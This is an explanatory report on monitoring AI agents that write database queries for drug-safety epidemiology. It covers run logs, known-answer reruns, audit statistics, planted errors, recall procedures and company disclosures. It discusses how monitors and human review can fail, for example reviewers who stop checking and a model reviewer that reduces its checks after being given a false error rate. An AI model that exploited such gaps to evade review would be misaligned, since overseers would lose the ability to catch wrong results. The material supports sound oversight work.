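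FastOMOP's recording layer stores each step from the user's question to the final answer, including the agents' reasoning, every tool call and the exact version of the prompt. When a result is wrong, an analyst can see whether the agent misread the question, picked the wrong codes or wrote a faulty query. A company should also record the versions of the model, code lists and vocabulary, and the date of the data. Otherwise, when a number changes, it may be unable to tell whether the patients or the software changed.

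A person still needs to read the record of a run, because software is not yet a good substitute for a human reader. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a program that searches the logs of failed coding agents for the step where the run first went wrong. It found the right step in 54% to 57% of cases when the mistake was near the middle of the run, but in only 19% to 26% when it was in the first fifth. In an epidemiological analysis, the agent interprets the question and chooses the codes near the start, so such a program may miss many of the mistakes made in those steps.

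### Rerunning questions with known answers

A company can keep a fixed set of questions with reference answers and rerun it whenever something changes. The questions should resemble what users ask. In *From Benchmarks to Production*, Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues (2026) describe a model that writes database queries at Kensho, a financial data company. They drew 359 test questions from six months of logged requests and had database experts write the reference queries. They kept the test questions separate from the solved examples shown to the model.

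The reference queries need checking too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* describes an AI reviewer that checks a reference query by running small test queries on the database. People then revise the query until the AI reviewer or a human SQL expert accepts it.

How to rerun the questions depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model or prompt | Run the questions on a frozen copy of the database |
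| Data | Run the reference queries and the model's queries on the new data, and compare them |
| Vocabulary | Have people recheck the reference code lists, then rerun |

The frozen copy matters because the correct answer to a counting question can change overnight. The Lancashire database in FastOMOP's tests, for example, receives new data every day. A company that uses a commercial model should also rerun the questions on a schedule, in case the provider changes the model without notice.

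A decline is easier to detect if the company reruns the same questions after an update than if it uses new ones. Suppose a system gets 285 of 300 questions right before an update and 277 afterwards. If these were two separate sets of questions, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). Now suppose they were the same 300 questions, and 10 answers went from right to wrong while 2 went from wrong to right. If the update made no real difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Models can answer differently from one run to the next, so the company should first run the old version twice to see how many answers change without an update.

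*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a four-month pilot of a related method with 18 engineers. The software reran a fixed set of cases before each new version of an agent went live, and a language model scored every step. It raised 23 alerts, of which 8 were genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. The paper's summary counts all 23 as detected declines, which is generous. The paper also describes an agent whose SQL got worse after the provider updated the model.

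To save time, the software first ran 10 cases, which took under five minutes, and ran a full set of at least 100 only if those passed. Such a quick test can detect a serious failure but will often miss a slight decline. If an update spoils 5% of answers, 10 random cases will include no spoiled answers 60% of the time, while 100 will almost always include at least one.

### Auditing released work

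Known-answer questions only measure performance on a test, so a company has to audit released work to learn how often people rely on wrong results. An auditor picks analyses at random after their release, so that nobody can take extra care over them, and redoes each one from the original request.

Suppose the auditor checks 100 released analyses and finds 3 wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%. A suitable 95% interval for small samples is the Wilson interval. If p is the share found wrong, n is the number checked and z is 1.96, its limits are:

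[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If auditors find 3 errors in a sample of 100 released analyses, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the error rate is 1.0% to 8.5%. For a company that releases 5,000 analyses a year, the best estimate is 150 wrong ones, with a plausible range of about 50 to 420. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every error in the analyses they check.

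The company could not conclude that the system's error rate is below 1%, because that would take about 300 audits without an error. If the next 100 audits found 6 errors, it also could not conclude that the system was getting worse, because a gap at least that large would appear about half the time even with no real change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%, the company would need to audit about 750 analyses in each period. Audits are therefore a slow way to notice a bad update, and rerunning analyses with known answers is much faster.

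Auditors also miss errors. If they catch 60% of the wrong analyses they examine, finding 3 suggests that about 5 were wrong, and the interval becomes roughly 1.7% to 14%.

A company should audit a larger share of its riskier work, but it then has to weight the results by each type's share of released work to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose it releases 900 simple counts and 100 drug comparisons, audits 50 of each, and finds that one count (2%) and five comparisons (10%) are wrong. The error rate in the audited sample is 6%, but the estimate for all released work is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%.

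Auditors should record what kind of error they find. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) suggests categories that suit epidemiology well, including the wrong data source, the wrong time window and the wrong "grain" (the unit each row represents). For example, an analysis has the wrong grain if it counts hospital stays instead of patients.

### Planted errors and records of corrections

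Someone outside the review team plants an error in a correct analysis, records the error in a private register and puts the analysis in the normal queue. After the review, that person withdraws the analysis before anyone can use it. The company then counts how many faulty analyses the reviewers caught and how many correct ones they rejected.

Good test errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors in ten research papers. The first errors were so basic that the test was too easy. Better ones often required deleting something, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. In a query, the equivalent would be deleting the look-back condition. A company can also reuse real errors from its own audits.

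*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Researchers deliberately made some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos wrong, then had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the errors. Experts who recognised a bad rating did not always change their own. A company should therefore also record whether an objection led to a correction. The percentages probably won't carry over to reviewing SQL, which is a very different task from rating videos.

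Planting one error a week gives about 50 results a year, enough for a rough estimate of the catch rate.

Reviewers' ordinary corrections are much more common but harder to interpret. Brice Dreamer, a consultant to drug manufacturers, told O'Connell in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* that companies should investigate if the correction rate drops to zero or review time suddenly falls. Either could mean that the system has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

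Planted errors can help to distinguish the two. In this invented example, the number of errors is the number of corrections divided by the catch rate:

| Period | Corrections per 100 analyses | Catch rate on planted errors | Estimated errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 10 | 60% | 17 |
| Autumn, if the system improved | 2 | 60% | 3 |
| Autumn, if reviewers stopped checking | 2 | 12% | 17 |

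Monitoring with planted errors only works if those errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, and if the company separates corrections of mistakes from changes made for wording or taste.

What a company tells its reviewers about the error rate may also affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts of company accounts. A full check took nine look-ups. According to the prompt, each look-up took 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The true rate was 30%. When the prompt falsely gave the rate as 3%, the model made 7.2 fewer look-ups per draft, which was sensible given that figure. People may react differently, but a company that tells its reviewers about a reassuring audit should make sure that the audit's error rate still applies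 to the current version of the system.

### A small mistake that fed later steps

In September 2026 the trade publication BioPharma Dive ran Mukherjee's *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (2026), about a chemistry agent that had to say whether a molecule had known side effects on the liver and bile ducts. The question matches an example in *ChemToolAgent* by Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), which is very probably where the story comes from. In that example, an agent using GPT-4o went wrong in four steps:

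1. It correctly chose a tool that predicts side effects from a molecule's structure, written in a text notation called SMILES. But it typed the extra label "SMILES:" in front of the structure, and the tool rejected the input.
2. It assumed that the structure itself was faulty and sent it to a second tool to tidy it up, with the same label. That tool rejected it too.
3. It gave up on the structure and asked a third tool about any compound with two broadly similar chemical features. The reply was a long, general warning that recommended monitoring the liver.
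4. It took this as evidence about the original molecule and answered "Yes". The correct answer was "No".

A person who saw only the final answer would have had no reason to doubt it, but the log contained two error messages. The simplest safeguard would have been a rule requiring the agent to stop and ask a person when a specialised tool fails twice. Similarly, an agent in epidemiology might fail to look up a drug's codes and write a list from memory instead. A rule could prevent it from running the query until the look-up succeeds.

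The example comes from an academic test of a 2024 model, not from an accident at a drug company. It was also unusual, since more than 99% of the 102 errors on these specialised tasks arose because a tool itself failed or returned a wrong result. A tool can return a wrong prediction without an error message.

Still, other evidence supports placing checks between steps. Guo and colleagues found that 63% of the failing steps in three kinds of agent, including one for data analysis, had inherited an error from an earlier step. Checking every step identified 89% of the failures, while checking only the final output identified 41%. Part of this gap is inevitable, because a check of the final output can detect an earlier failure only if it visibly affects the result. *Mozi* (2026), which describes an agent for drug discovery, argues for a quality check between stages because hours of computing are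 wasted if the agent starts with a form of a protein that is unrelated to the disease.

In an epidemiological analysis, a person could check the code list and the cohort, while automatic rules check the smaller steps in between for problems such as failed look-ups and empty tables.

### Limits and recalls

Monitoring needs a rule about what happens when the figures look bad. A company should choose the limit in advance, because it will be tempted to explain away an awkward result afterwards. Suppose it has allowed simple counts to go out unreviewed on the understanding that at most 1% are wrong. Each quarter it audits 50 of them, and if it finds two or more errors, all simple counts return to full review:

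| True error rate | Chance that the limit triggers in a quarter |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 97% |

Even if the true rate stays at 1%, the company has a 31% chance of at least one unnecessary return to full review in a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the company has a 28% chance of noticing nothing in the first quarter. Auditing more analyses reduces both problems. A single error may justify returning to full review where the result affects patient safety.

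A company can also limit the damage from an update by introducing it gradually. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) describes a partial rollout where a new version handles a small share of the work and the software automatically restores the old version if accuracy falls. To measure a query writer's accuracy during the rollout, the company would need to give it questions with known answers, because nobody knows at the time whether its live answers are correct.

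If an audit uncovers a faulty query or code list, correcting it for the future is not enough. The company also has to recall the results that relied on it:

1. Search the records for every analysis that used the same code list, template or version of the prompt.
2. Rerun each one with the fault corrected, on the data as they were at the time.
3. Compare the old and new results, and decide whether the difference could have changed a decision.
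4. Tell everyone who used a result that has changed materially, including a regulator if it was in a submission.

The fourth step is likely to be the hardest, because FastOMOP's record ends with the answer to the user, who may then copy the number into a slide, a trial plan or a safety file. The company therefore needs to attach an identifier to every result and ask people to keep it wherever they copy the number. The search found no test of how completely a company can recall results in this way.

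### What companies disclose

Kensho gives the most detailed account of any company. Sehanobish and colleagues explain that live questions come without reference answers, so the company watches for indirect signs of trouble. These include failed queries, empty or unexpectedly large results, an unusual number of blank values, poor user ratings, and users who rephrase the same question. If the overall figures stay poor, staff review the prompts and the solved examples.

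Most of these signs would not reveal a silent error. For example, neither faulty version of the drug X query would return an empty table, a huge one or any blanks. On the company's own test, at least 99% of the queries ran, but only 68.8% of the answers about company finances and 65.2% of those about transactions were right. Some of the failures were trivial, such as a missing column that nobody needed. Counting those answers as right raised the figures to about 85% and 76%, which still leaves roughly one answer in five wrong.

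Kensho's published figures come from a test with an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, not from an audit of the answers customers received. Drug companies have published less about monitoring. Bayer said in 2024 that use of its system was monitored and supervised, and has since reported how many people use its newer system and how often. Neither statement shows what share of the answers people relied on was wrong.

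Companies may still monitor their systems without publishing the results. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* describes monitoring of such agents as rare in practice, but it surveys published research and may miss what companies do privately. Measuring the error rate of a running system takes expert time, and a company that publishes one probably looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. A useful disclosure would only need to state how many released analyses the company audited, how it chose them, how many were wrong, and what share of planted errors its auditors caught.
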